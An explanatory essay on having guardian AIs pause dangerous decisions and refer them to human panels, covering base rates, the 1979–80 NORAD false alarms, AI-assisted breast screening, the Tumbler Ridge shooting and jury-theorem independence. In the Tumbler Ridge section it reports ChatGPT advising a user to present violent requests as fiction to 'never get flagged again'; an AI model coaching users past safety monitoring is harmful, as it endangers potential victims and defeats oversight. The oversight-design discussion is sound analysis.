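# Escalating AI-flagged decisions to panels of independent human reviewers

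## What does it mean to send an AI's warning to a panel?

Escalation to a human panel is a proposed safeguard for decisions that could end in catastrophe. An AI monitors the decisions of a government, a company or some other powerful body. When it judges that a decision is a dangerous mistake, it pauses the decision and refers it to a group of people, whose vote decides whether it goes ahead.

### The terms, and a running example

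A *guardian AI* is an AI whose task is to prevent catastrophes, including those its own users might cause. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, imagined a mildly superhuman machine that would hold off the runaway growth of machine intelligence until people understood it better. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963, lists the powers Goertzel had in mind, including a worldwide surveillance network and final control of all robots. It also reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making such a machine safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making any powerful AI friendly. A guardian AI that can only pause a decision and call in people requires much less trust, but it still requires some, because it picks the cases and supplies much of what the reviewers know about them.

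A *flag* is the AI's statement that a particular decision is likely to be a catastrophic mistake, and the *decision-maker* is the person or body whose decision the AI has flagged. *Escalation* means pausing the flagged decision and passing it to a *panel* of human reviewers, who vote to allow or block it. The *default outcome* is what happens to the decision if the panel does not reach a verdict.

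Engineers already use "escalation" in a narrower sense. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a design for governing AI agents in which the agent suspends its own action, explains why and hands the choice to a person. It does so when a rule forbids the action outright, when the action is irreversible, or when the agent cannot tell whether the action is permissible. A guardian AI instead stops someone else's action, and that person may well be the most powerful in the organization. The usual advice to refer a hard case to one's superior does not help when the superior made the decision.

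Suppose a new disease is spreading, and a government orders the release of a self-spreading vaccine, a modified live virus that passes from vaccinated people to others and immunises them too. The government's AI flags the order because it judges that the vaccine virus is likely to change as it spreads and become a worse pathogen than the one it was meant to stop. Nine reviewers must decide how to respond to the warning.

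The order makes some sense. The mathematical models in *Controlling epidemics with transmissible vaccines* indicate that such a vaccine would reduce both the number of doses to manufacture and the time needed to reach everyone. The advantage over an ordinary vaccine is largest when officials see an epidemic coming but have too little time to protect the whole population by injection.

The flag also has a basis in published work. Max Planck Society's *Animal vaccines with self-spreading viruses* describes a long-standing consensus that many changes to viral genomes are likely to be unstable in the open environment. *Towards a Sustainable One Health Approach to Crimean–Congo Hemorrhagic Fever Prevention*, a review of work on a tick-borne fever, lists "reversion to virulence", in which the weakened virus regains its ability to cause disease, among the serious drawbacks of transmissible vaccines.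 Filippa Lentzos and colleagues warned in *Science* that the consequences could be irreversible, according to King's College London's *Greater controls are needed to tackle potential risks from lab-made 'self-spreading' viruses* (2022).

Other specialists see a way round the danger. If the designers insert genes from the pathogen into a virus that already circulates in the population, mutations that delete those genes turn the vaccine back into the original carrier virus. *Evolution and containment of transmissible recombinant vector vaccines* works out when such a vaccine would die out this way. The real research is about animals. *Fine-tuning the evolutionary stability of recombinant herpesviral transmissible vaccines*, by Chan, Nuismer and colleagues (2024), is concerned with diseases that spill over from wildlife. *Rabies in a postpandemic world* points out that it is an open question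 whether any such vaccine can spread well enough to work and still look controllable to regulators. So the nine reviewers cannot look up the answer, and have to judge a disputed question about an untried human vaccine while people are dying.

A panel can make two kinds of error. It makes a *missed catastrophe* when it lets a catastrophic decision proceed, as when it approves the release and the vaccine turns into a new disease. It makes a *mistaken block* when it stops a sound decision, as when it forbids the release of a vaccine that would have worked and the outbreak kills people the vaccine would have saved. Both errors lead to deaths here, but a government can still release a blocked vaccine next month if better data arrive, while nobody can recall a virus that spreads by itself.

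When a panel doesn't reach a decision, the default outcome determines who benefits. If the default is to block the release, anyone who can keep the reviewers from voting can stop it, whereas if the default is to proceed, the government only has to outlast the reviewers.

### Warning, delay, escalation, veto

Escalation is intermediate in strength among the several things a guardian AI might do with its judgment.

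| Arrangement | What the AI can do alone | Who has the last word | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | State its concern | Decision-maker | The decision-maker ignores it |
| Delay | Hold the decision for a fixed time | Decision-maker | The decision-maker waits it out |
| Escalation | Hold the decision until the panel votes or the default outcome applies | Panel | The reviewers err, stall or give way to pressure |
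| Veto | Stop the decision | AI | The AI errs and nobody can correct it |

A warning takes little effort and doesn't change who has authority. Present practice for commercial AI stays close to this end of the range. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, favours raising concerns, asking questions or declining a task over "unilateral intervention". Its reasons would also apply to a guardian AI. The model often sees only part of the situation and may not know of a legitimate explanation, or that somebody else is already dealing with the problem. It cannot always check a claim or talk to a colleague. Somebody may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. Its errors can repeat across many conversations, and a chain of plausible steps can lead it to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on.

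An AI that declines to help can stop a decision only if the decision-maker needs that AI to carry it out. A government with a warehouse full of vaccine can have other people distribute it. A committee without the power to block a decision is no stronger a safeguard, because it can only issue warnings. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the EU's data protection supervisor, recounts that when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

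A fixed delay adds time for second thoughts and fresh data, which may be enough if the decision-maker is hasty. A determined decision-maker will wait it out. In the outbreak, as many people would die during the delay as during a panel's deliberation of the same length, but nobody new would consider the question.

The veto is fast, nobody can stall it, and there are no reviewers to threaten. But it depends entirely on the AI having the right facts and values. On values, University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* asks whether people are ready for "ethical overlords" that curtail their options for their own good. Designers of much simpler systems have also withheld the veto from software. *AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the software rank cases and queue them for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". The reasoning is that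 automation should move slowly when an error would deprive someone of aid, though it can move fast when an error would only waste a trip.

Escalation divides the veto between the AI, which can pause a decision, and the human panel, which can block it. The pause is itself an intervention, so Anthropic's reasons for caution apply to it too. They are weaker here because people grant the AI this power in advance and the pause ends with the panel's verdict.

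### Why even an accurate AI needs a check

It may seem that a good enough AI would make the panel unnecessary. A little arithmetic shows why this is harder than it looks.

Take 10,000 major decisions, of which 10 are catastrophic. The AI catches 99% of the catastrophic ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It therefore produces about 10 true flags (99% of 10) and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990). Of roughly 110 flags, 10 are right, or about 9%. In symbols:

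P(catastrophic | flag) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The flag is still very informative. Before it, the odds that a given decision is catastrophic are about 1 to 1,000; after it, they are about 1 to 10. But sound decisions are so much more numerous that even a 1% error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones. Catching all 10 catastrophes instead of 99% of them would hardly change the share of flags that are right, which is 9%. Cutting the error rate on sound decisions from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to half.

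The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a very similar case for lie detectors. It supposes 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research gives reason to expect. If the test is set to catch most spies, 8 of them fail it, along with 1,598 loyal employees. If it is set to protect loyal employees, only 39 of them fail, but only 2 spies are caught. The council advised using a failed test, if at all, only to trigger a detailed investigation and never as grounds for action against an employee. Escalation likewise treats an AI's flag as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for action.

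The council also noted that medicine can tolerate imperfect screening because a more accurate second test often exists, while the polygraph has no such test. A panel can serve as a second test of an AI's warning even if it is less accurate than the AI, provided that it makes different mistakes. Suppose that the nine reviewers block 90% of the catastrophic decisions flagged to them and wrongly block 10% of the sound ones. That is a much worse record than the AI's, but a vote to block would still raise the odds that a flagged decision is catastrophic from about 1 in 10 to nearly even. Of the 19 or so decisions they blocked, about 9 would be real catastrophes. If the reviewers only repeat the AI's reasoning, their votes don't change the odds.

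With the same invented figures, if the decision-maker ignores every warning, all 10 catastrophes happen and no sound decisions are lost. Under an AI veto, an average of 0.1 catastrophes happen and 100 sound decisions are lost. With the panel, about 1.1 catastrophes happen and 10 sound decisions are lost. Compared with the veto, the panel preserves about 90 more sound decisions but allows one more catastrophe on average.

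On these numbers, a veto is better than a panel if a missed catastrophe is more than about 90 times as bad as a mistaken block, and some catastrophes surely are that bad. A panel can narrow the gap by blocking more readily. A stronger argument for panels is that nobody knows the error rates used in this calculation. Catastrophic decisions are rare, so there is no long record of them on which to measure an AI's error rates. An AI with subtly wrong values, or one that an adversary has fed false data, might have a far higher rate of false flags than its tests suggested, and under a veto no one would be able to find out.

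On these numbers, a panel that lets every flagged decision proceed is right ten times out of eleven but prevents no catastrophes. The share of correct verdicts is therefore a poor measure of a panel, and wrongly blocked decisions should be counted separately from wrongly approved ones. The panel also sees only what the AI flags. If the AI catches 2 catastrophes in 10, matching the polygraph's detection rate at its stricter setting, the other 8 never reach the reviewers. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in a screening test can lead officials to relax their other precautions, and a government with a guardian AI and a distinguished panel might be tempted to do the same.

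### The case for a panel

The AI may be wrong about the facts, and if catastrophes are rare, most of its flags will be false alarms. It may also be wrong about what matters. Anthropic concedes that training can leave its models with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the models being aware of it, and cites this as a reason for people to remain able to correct them. In the vaccine case, an AI could predict the biology perfectly and still weigh a small chance of a new pathogen against thousands of certain deaths in a way that hardly anyone would endorse, and reviewers can ask how it weighed them.

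Another argument for a panel is that the decision-maker may be the threat. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that a perfectly loyal AI can still be part of a disaster if the person it serves is staging a coup. Governments have so far depended on officials and soldiers to refuse or stall in such cases. The paper gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. As AI systems take over such jobs, fewer people remain who could refuse. Among other remedies, the paper proposes automatically flagging suspicious AI behaviour to outside bodies such as congressional committees or the court that reviews American intelligence surveillance. A panel would go further because it could also stop the decision. This seems the strongest reason for having one, because neither a warning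 nor a delay would stop a decision-maker who means to go ahead.

People may also accept a verdict from other people that they would resist from a machine. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems whose features varied at random. Having a human make the decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The right to a human re-review after a rejection added 16 points. That effect did not grow as the system's errors became more common, though we would expect it to if people wanted an appeal only because it corrects mistakes.

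The finding gives only limited support for panels. Job seekers judging a screening tool are in a very different position from a cabinet whose emergency order has just been stopped. And if people value human review regardless of how many errors there are to correct, they may also value a panel that corrects nothing. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people prefer human review because they expect human reviewers to be easier to influence. A government might welcome a panel for the same reason. The preference also changes with presentation. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes research in which people viewed AI more favorably after thinking about the weaknesses of human decisions. Acceptance of a panel is therefore a reason to expect that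 its verdict will stick, but it isn't evidence that the verdict is correct.

### The case against

Delay is the most obvious drawback of panel review. If infections double every week, they quadruple during two weeks of hearings. Since about ten flags in eleven are false, most of the decisions delayed would be sound ones, and an enemy who learned how to trigger a flag could use the panel to slow a government down in a crisis. We can estimate how quickly people decide under pressure from the records of existing review bodies, but not how much a week's delay would matter in the next outbreak, so a deadline has to rest on a guess about that.

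Competence is a harder matter. EDPS states that adding a human to an automated process does not by itself improve outcomes. Its paper draws on Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. This irony grows as the guardian AI becomes more capable. One sign of it in practice comes from an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the officers had good reason to trust the system or approved its recommendations without checking them.

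The same paper lists four conditions for human oversight to work, taken from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the job. Escalation supplies the means by definition, but it doesn't guarantee the other three. The nine reviewers may know only what the AI has told them about the vaccine, they may fear for their careers, or they may care more about pleasing the minister than about the virus. Evidence can help more with this objection than with the others, because researchers can give people good and bad machine advice and count how often they follow it, and can use voting theory to work out how much nine opinions are worth when they aren't independent.

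A panel is also another body that a powerful party could capture, so that its verdicts follow that party's wishes instead of the merits. Courts, regulators and inspectorates have long faced such pressure, and researchers can study their history, though they can't reproduce in a laboratory a head of government pressuring a reviewer.

The evidence is weakest on leaks. Nine reviewers and their staff would learn of decisions that a government may have good reason to keep secret, and news that it had paused a military operation or a vaccine release could do harm whatever the panel decided. The experiments on human oversight measure accuracy and attention, which don't show whether people keep secrets. Past leaks are also an uncertain guide, because those that nobody traced are missing from the record. A smaller panel would presumably leak less, but it would also provide less of the independent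 judgment that is the reason for convening one.

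## What happened when machine warnings went to groups of people?

Groups of people have been judging warnings from machines for decades, though nobody set these groups up to restrain a government. In 1979 and 1980, American officers assessed computer reports of a Soviet missile attack. Radiologists now decide what to do with breast scans that an AI has marked as suspicious. In 2025, staff at OpenAI decided what to do about a ChatGPT user who committed a mass shooting eight months later.

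### The missile alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, collected data from satellites and radars, processed them by computer and sent the results to other command posts, including Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, and the Pentagon's command center. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), duty officers who saw a suspicious reading first held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the third stage, the "missile attack conference", included the president.

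Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, the lowest level, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences. Two of the four threat assessment conferences followed false warnings from NORAD's computers, and the other two followed detections of real objects. In October 1979 a radar picked up a falling rocket body, and in March 1980 one of four missiles that Soviet forces fired in training seemed at first to be heading for the United States.

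On November 9, 1979, test data simulating a mass attack got into the live warning system. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the display had shown more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Officers outside NORAD noticed the discrepancy within a minute because some sensor data reached them without going through NORAD's computers.

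Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, took off before the verdict, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In Robert Gates's account, which the archive quotes, a telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of some 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches.

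The conference may not have gone as smoothly as Brown reported. According to a headline in another National Security Archive document collection, NORAD concluded "attack was underway" eight minutes after the missiles appeared on its screens, which is hard to reconcile with a conclusive dismissal within six minutes. NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the outset. Their reassuring account and Brown's both come from officials who had a system to defend. The cause also remained partly unclear. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

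A failing circuit caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. On June 3 the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

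Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why officers rejected the data within minutes: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different data. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that the Pentagon's display at one point showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. Only the first reason, the lack of sensor detections, rested on evidence independent of the faulty circuit. The officers could not have relied on the other two if the false data had been consistent and realistic.

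Although the officers had doubts from the beginning, it took 32 minutes to close the conference, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile. The duty officer at the Pentagon had called it largely to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But calling a threat assessment conference itself triggered precautions. Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. A guardian AI's panel could have the same side effect if people outside it treat its meeting as news of a catastrophe.

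Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault and reproduced the false alarm. Engineers had installed a software check to catch a repeat, but bomber crews still started their engines again. The alert lasted 17 minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference for that day, probably by mistake. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, says the alarm did not reach that level, and the Pentagon's account agrees.

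The most instructive repair was a change in procedure. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, according to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the command was to wait for confirmation before alerting them, either from NORAD expressing confidence in its own system or from data sent directly by the sensors.

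NORAD's commander made the assessment in these conferences, without a vote. A finding of no threat ended the matter before it reached the president. A finding that an attack was under way would only have informed the president's decision about whether to retaliate.

Brown took the episodes as proof that human safeguards worked. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that more nervous officials might have launched the bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment or if relations had been worse. Since every alarm was false, the record doesn't show how often the officers would have missed a real attack, and a group that dismissed every warning without examining it would have done just as well. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have recognized a real attack that began amid stray data. Dismissing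 the warning was also the cautious choice in 1980, because the irreversible act would have been retaliation. If the nine reviewers of the vaccine order dismissed the AI's flag, they would be letting the irreversible act go ahead.

### Breast scans that an AI marks as suspicious

Breast screening fills part of that gap, because researchers can find out within a few years which women had cancer. In Germany, two radiologists read each set of scans independently. If either finds something suspicious, both meet with at least one head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

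*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers the screening of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites, where radiologists could add an AI to this routine. The AI tagged more than half of the scans as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan to be clear but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

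Among the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the AI, the numbers fell at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Alerts that changed the radiologist's mind | 1,077 |
| Women called back after such a change | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

Radiologists changed their minds after 48% of the alerts, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women called back after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 15% of all the women called back in the study. The radiologists therefore screened out most of the false alarms. They rejected 1,156 alerts, and we don't know how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues left that question to a follow-up two to three years later. They count the 204 cancers found after alerts as ones that would otherwise have been missed. That may be a slight overcount,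 since the second radiologist might have caught some.

People also corrected the AI when it wrongly tagged scans as normal. Consensus conferences discussed 8,032 scans with normal tags and found 20 cancers among those women. Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds to read a scan in the safety net and 16 seconds to read one tagged as normal.

Overall, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI, and some chose after seeing that it had tagged the scan as normal. Because the study was not randomized, the comparison relies on a statistical correction.

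In two Swedish studies, screening with AI detected more cancers. In MASAI, a randomized trial, an AI score determined whether one radiologist or two would read a scan. Eisemann and colleagues' summary of the early results gives a 20% increase in cancers detected, with a margin of error from no gain to 50%, and a rise in callbacks from 2.0% to 2.2%. ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of the two radiologists with an AI and found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer callbacks. These figures describe whole workflows and don't show how people responded to a particular flag.

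In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two London centers, with 39 months of follow-up. They replaced the original second reader with Google's AI. Where the center's rules called for arbitration, pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers settled the case together. Because the scans were old, the pairs' verdicts affected no patient, and the researchers knew who had later developed cancer.

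Before arbitration, the AI and the first human reader had between them flagged 34% of the cancers that doctors originally found only at the next screening round, compared with 13% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8% and 5.5%. The reviewing pairs had overruled 93 correct AI flags, 80 of them for cancers that the original screening had missed.

In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers knew the tumor's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were not being careless. Based on the percentages that Warren and colleagues report, arbitration spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a needless callback but dismissed about 117 cancers that at least one reader, human or machine, had flagged. That is about 33 false alarms removed for each cancer missed, which might be a reasonable trade in screening but would be a terrible one if each missed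 warning led to a pandemic.

The readers often also had earlier scans of the same woman, which were available in 75% of the overruled cases, compared with about 50% of all cases that went to arbitration with the AI. In two thirds of the overruled cases with earlier scans, readers said the scans had affected their decision. The extra evidence evidently didn't guarantee a better decision, though these figures don't show how often the earlier scans misled readers.

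*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of live British screening, describes the arrangement most like escalation. Two or three human readers first reached a decision without seeing the AI's opinion. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the suspicious area marked and instructions to call back even women with subtle changes. The AI's flag alone could trigger this panel review, whereas the German alert went no further if the radiologist who saw it disagreed and the other radiologist found nothing.

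It is still unclear what a panel should do if it examines the area the AI flagged and sees nothing. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* lists this as a question for future research. In screening, reviewers can at least act on suspicion alone, because an ultrasound or a biopsy will follow.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. It banned the account but did not tell the police. The account's 18-year-old owner used a second account after the ban, and on February 10, 2026 killed two relatives at home and then five students and an educator at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It is less clear how much of the detection was automatic. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays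 the Guardian's reporting, credits it to OpenAI's safety team.

What happened inside OpenAI is in dispute. The Wall Street Journal reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police after the ban, but the company decided against it (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). Several lawsuits allege that the global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the recommendation (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies the claims.

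British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21, 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled the safety team. It asks for damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province cites the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal for its claim about Altman, so the newspaper report and the lawsuit shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

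The staff had only the person's typed words to judge from, and text alone is rarely enough to tell whether someone is planning violence or fantasizing about it. Police could have gathered other evidence by looking for weapons or speaking to the family, but the decision not to refer the case prevented this.

That doesn't prove the decision was unreasonable given what the company knew. If few of the users who write such things ever hurt anyone, most referrals would be false alarms, like most of a guardian AI's flags. But calling the police is a much milder step than blocking a government's order, and here several lives were at risk.

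The reviewers were probably short of time as well. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages. We can't tell from this how long anyone spent on this account, but it suggests that a guardian AI with a low threshold for flags could overwhelm its panel long before anybody tried to corrupt it.

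OpenAI has since changed its rules and says it would refer the same account to the police today. It also says it has become better at detecting people who return after a ban. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province contends that Altman apologized but never delivered the changes he had promised. Mark Follman of Mother Jones, who reviewed much of the attacker's chat history, found that ChatGPT had advised the user of the second account to present violent requests as fiction so that they would "never get flagged again". In late September, OpenAI had still not told him whether its systems ever flagged that account. If they didn't, human reviewers had no opportunity to assess it.

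### Whether reviewers had other evidence, and whether anyone had to obey them

| Case | Evidence besides the flag | Time | What the verdict settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile alarms | Satellites and radars, some of them on direct lines | Minutes | Whether the alert continued; retaliation remained the president's decision |
| Breast screening | The reviewers' own reading of the scan, and often earlier scans | Usually a minute or two for one reader, plus any conference | Whether to call the woman back |
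| Tumbler Ridge | Apparently only the user's chats | Not known | Nothing, if the lawsuits are right, because leaders could overrule the staff |

The officers in 1980 had the best kind of second source, because a broken circuit at NORAD could not affect what the satellites detected. The radiologists mostly had a second look at the same image, which worked well against false alarms but poorly for early tumors that people find hard to see. Reviewers who find no support for a flag are inclined to reject it, which is right if the machine is broken but wrong if it has detected something they can't. The vaccine panel would have no source comparable to the satellites, since the virus would not yet be in circulation. The nearest equivalent would be laboratory data on the virus's stability that the AI had neither produced nor selected, and someone would have to start collecting them before the AI raised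 the flag.

The reviewers' verdict was final only in screening, where nobody powerful cared which way it went for a particular woman. In the OpenAI case, where executives allegedly had the company's image to protect, the staff could only recommend. Three cases are too few to show that reviewers lose authority whenever the stakes rise for the people in charge. But the vaccine panel would need a radiologist's power to decide and would have to use it against a government that badly wanted the other answer, which none of these groups had to do.

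## What makes a reviewer independent?

Each of the nine vaccine reviewers would have to stand up to a government that wants the release, judge a warning from an AI that supplied most of the evidence, and vote alongside eight colleagues. "Independent" could therefore mean independent of the government, of the AI or of the other reviewers, and none of these guarantees the others.

### Independent of whom?

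*Structural independence* means that the decision-maker cannot reward, punish or select reviewers, or deprive them of resources such as money, staff or documents, in order to change a verdict. *Epistemic independence* means that a reviewer's judgment rests at least partly on grounds that do not come from the AI. Reviewers are independent of one another to the extent that they make mistakes on different cases. This is measured by *error correlation*, which runs from 0, when their mistakes are unrelated, to 1, when they are always wrong together.

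Nine retired judges with guaranteed pensions and a protected budget would be structurally independent. But if everything they know about the virus comes from the AI's report, they are not epistemically independent, and a serious mistake in the report is likely to mislead all nine.

Nine virologists at a government laboratory who tested the virus themselves would have epistemic independence. But the minister could still close their laboratory, and if they all used the same contaminated batch of samples, they would all be wrong.

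Reviewers who are independent only of each other are harder to find, because reviewers who depend on the same minister or the same AI tend to err together. Suppose that nine officials whom the minister can dismiss sit in separate rooms, and each reads an AI report on a different part of the evidence. Their errors may be unrelated if the minister has kept his wishes to himself and the mistakes in one report have nothing to do with those in the next. But officials can usually guess what a minister wants, and a flaw in the AI would probably affect all nine reports.

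### How opinions can be linked without contact

*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes causal dependence, in which one person's opinion influences another's, from probabilistic dependence, in which learning one person's opinion changes the odds of another's. Opinions that share a cause can be probabilistically dependent even if neither influences the other.

Some dependence of this kind is a good sign. If two jurors are competent, one juror's belief that the defendant is guilty is evidence of guilt, and so evidence that the other juror believes it too. The shared cause here is the truth, but other shared causes are a problem. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, sunny weather makes jurors see the good in a defendant. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun is shining, and therefore that the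 next juror will acquit as well.

Reviewers' judgments can have common causes, and shared evidence is a more important one than the weather. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a team of doctors who rely on a pregnancy test that gives a rare false negative. The doctors will probably all be wrong, even if they are highly competent and never talk to each other. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also lists shared concepts, methods and hypotheses as common causes, and warns that secret voting removes none of them.

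Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four notions of independence. Under each, once we know certain facts, learning one person's opinion doesn't help us predict another's. The conditions in the table assume that no reviewer's opinion influences another's.

| Notion of independence | What we already know | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Nothing | The opinions share no causes |
| State-conditional | The right answer | The right answer is the only shared cause |
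| Common-cause-conditional | Every shared cause | Always |
| Problem-conditional | Every shared cause and the right answer | Always, unless the right answer depends on the opinions themselves or on several things that different reviewers saw separately |

The exception in the last row can arise when reviewers divide up the work. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe two agents who each watch one of two suspects. The suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon. If we know that they did not meet and that one agent saw his suspect leave, the other suspect must have stayed at home, so one agent's opinion reveals the other's. The same would happen on a panel if one reviewer studied whether the vaccine virus mutates, another studied whether a mutant would spread, and disaster required both. This kind of dependence is harmless, because when one agent is wrong the other is right.

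Condorcet's 1785 argument for trusting majorities usually assumes state-conditional independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this assumption seldom holds, because people who judge the same question nearly always share evidence. Problem-conditional independence is easier to defend, but it supports a weaker conclusion. On some problems the shared evidence is misleading, and most people who see it will get the answer wrong. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's simplest model, as a panel grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the evidence is not misleading. If the AI's reports mislead their readers in one case out of ten, a panel with no other information cannot be right more than 90% of the time, however many members it has.

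### Following a leader

A reviewer who listens to the AI may still be independent. In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Estlund (1994) argues that influence doesn't necessarily make votes dependent. He disagrees with John Rawls, who wrote in 1971 that citizens' votes are clearly not independent because discussion influences them. Estlund considers voters who tend to follow an opinion leader, and he assumes that the leader has no vote. This fits a guardian AI, which raises the flag but doesn't sit on the panel.

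For Estlund, two reviewers A and B are independent if

P(A right and B right) = P(A right) × P(B right).

He gives an example with a leader who is right 80% of the time. In 100 cases, the results look like this:

| | Both reviewers right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right (80 cases) | 26 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Leader wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All cases | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |

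Each reviewer is right in 60 of the 100 cases and agrees with the leader in 60. Both are right in 36 cases, which is 60% of 60%, so the reviewers are independent by the definition above. In Estlund's comparison case without deference, the reviewers are right only 55% of the time. Following the leader can therefore make reviewers more accurate without making them dependent on each other.

The condition is that reviewers who agree with the leader at least half the time must be right at least as often as they agree. For example, two people who each agree with the leader 90% of the time, and choose separately when to differ, will agree with each other in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). Two independent people who are each right 90% of the time would agree equally often, but two who are each right only 60% of the time would agree in just 52% of cases. If the leader's followers are right only 60% of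 the time, their extra agreement comes from sharing the leader's opinions, including the mistaken ones.

Estlund says the condition requires followers to add some wisdom of their own. Suppose a newspaper's editorials are right 70% of the time and a reader follows them in seven cases out of ten. If he picks the seven at random, he will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), short of the 70% he needs. A reader who knows the newspaper's weaknesses could reach 70%, because he would tend to disagree with it when it is wrong.

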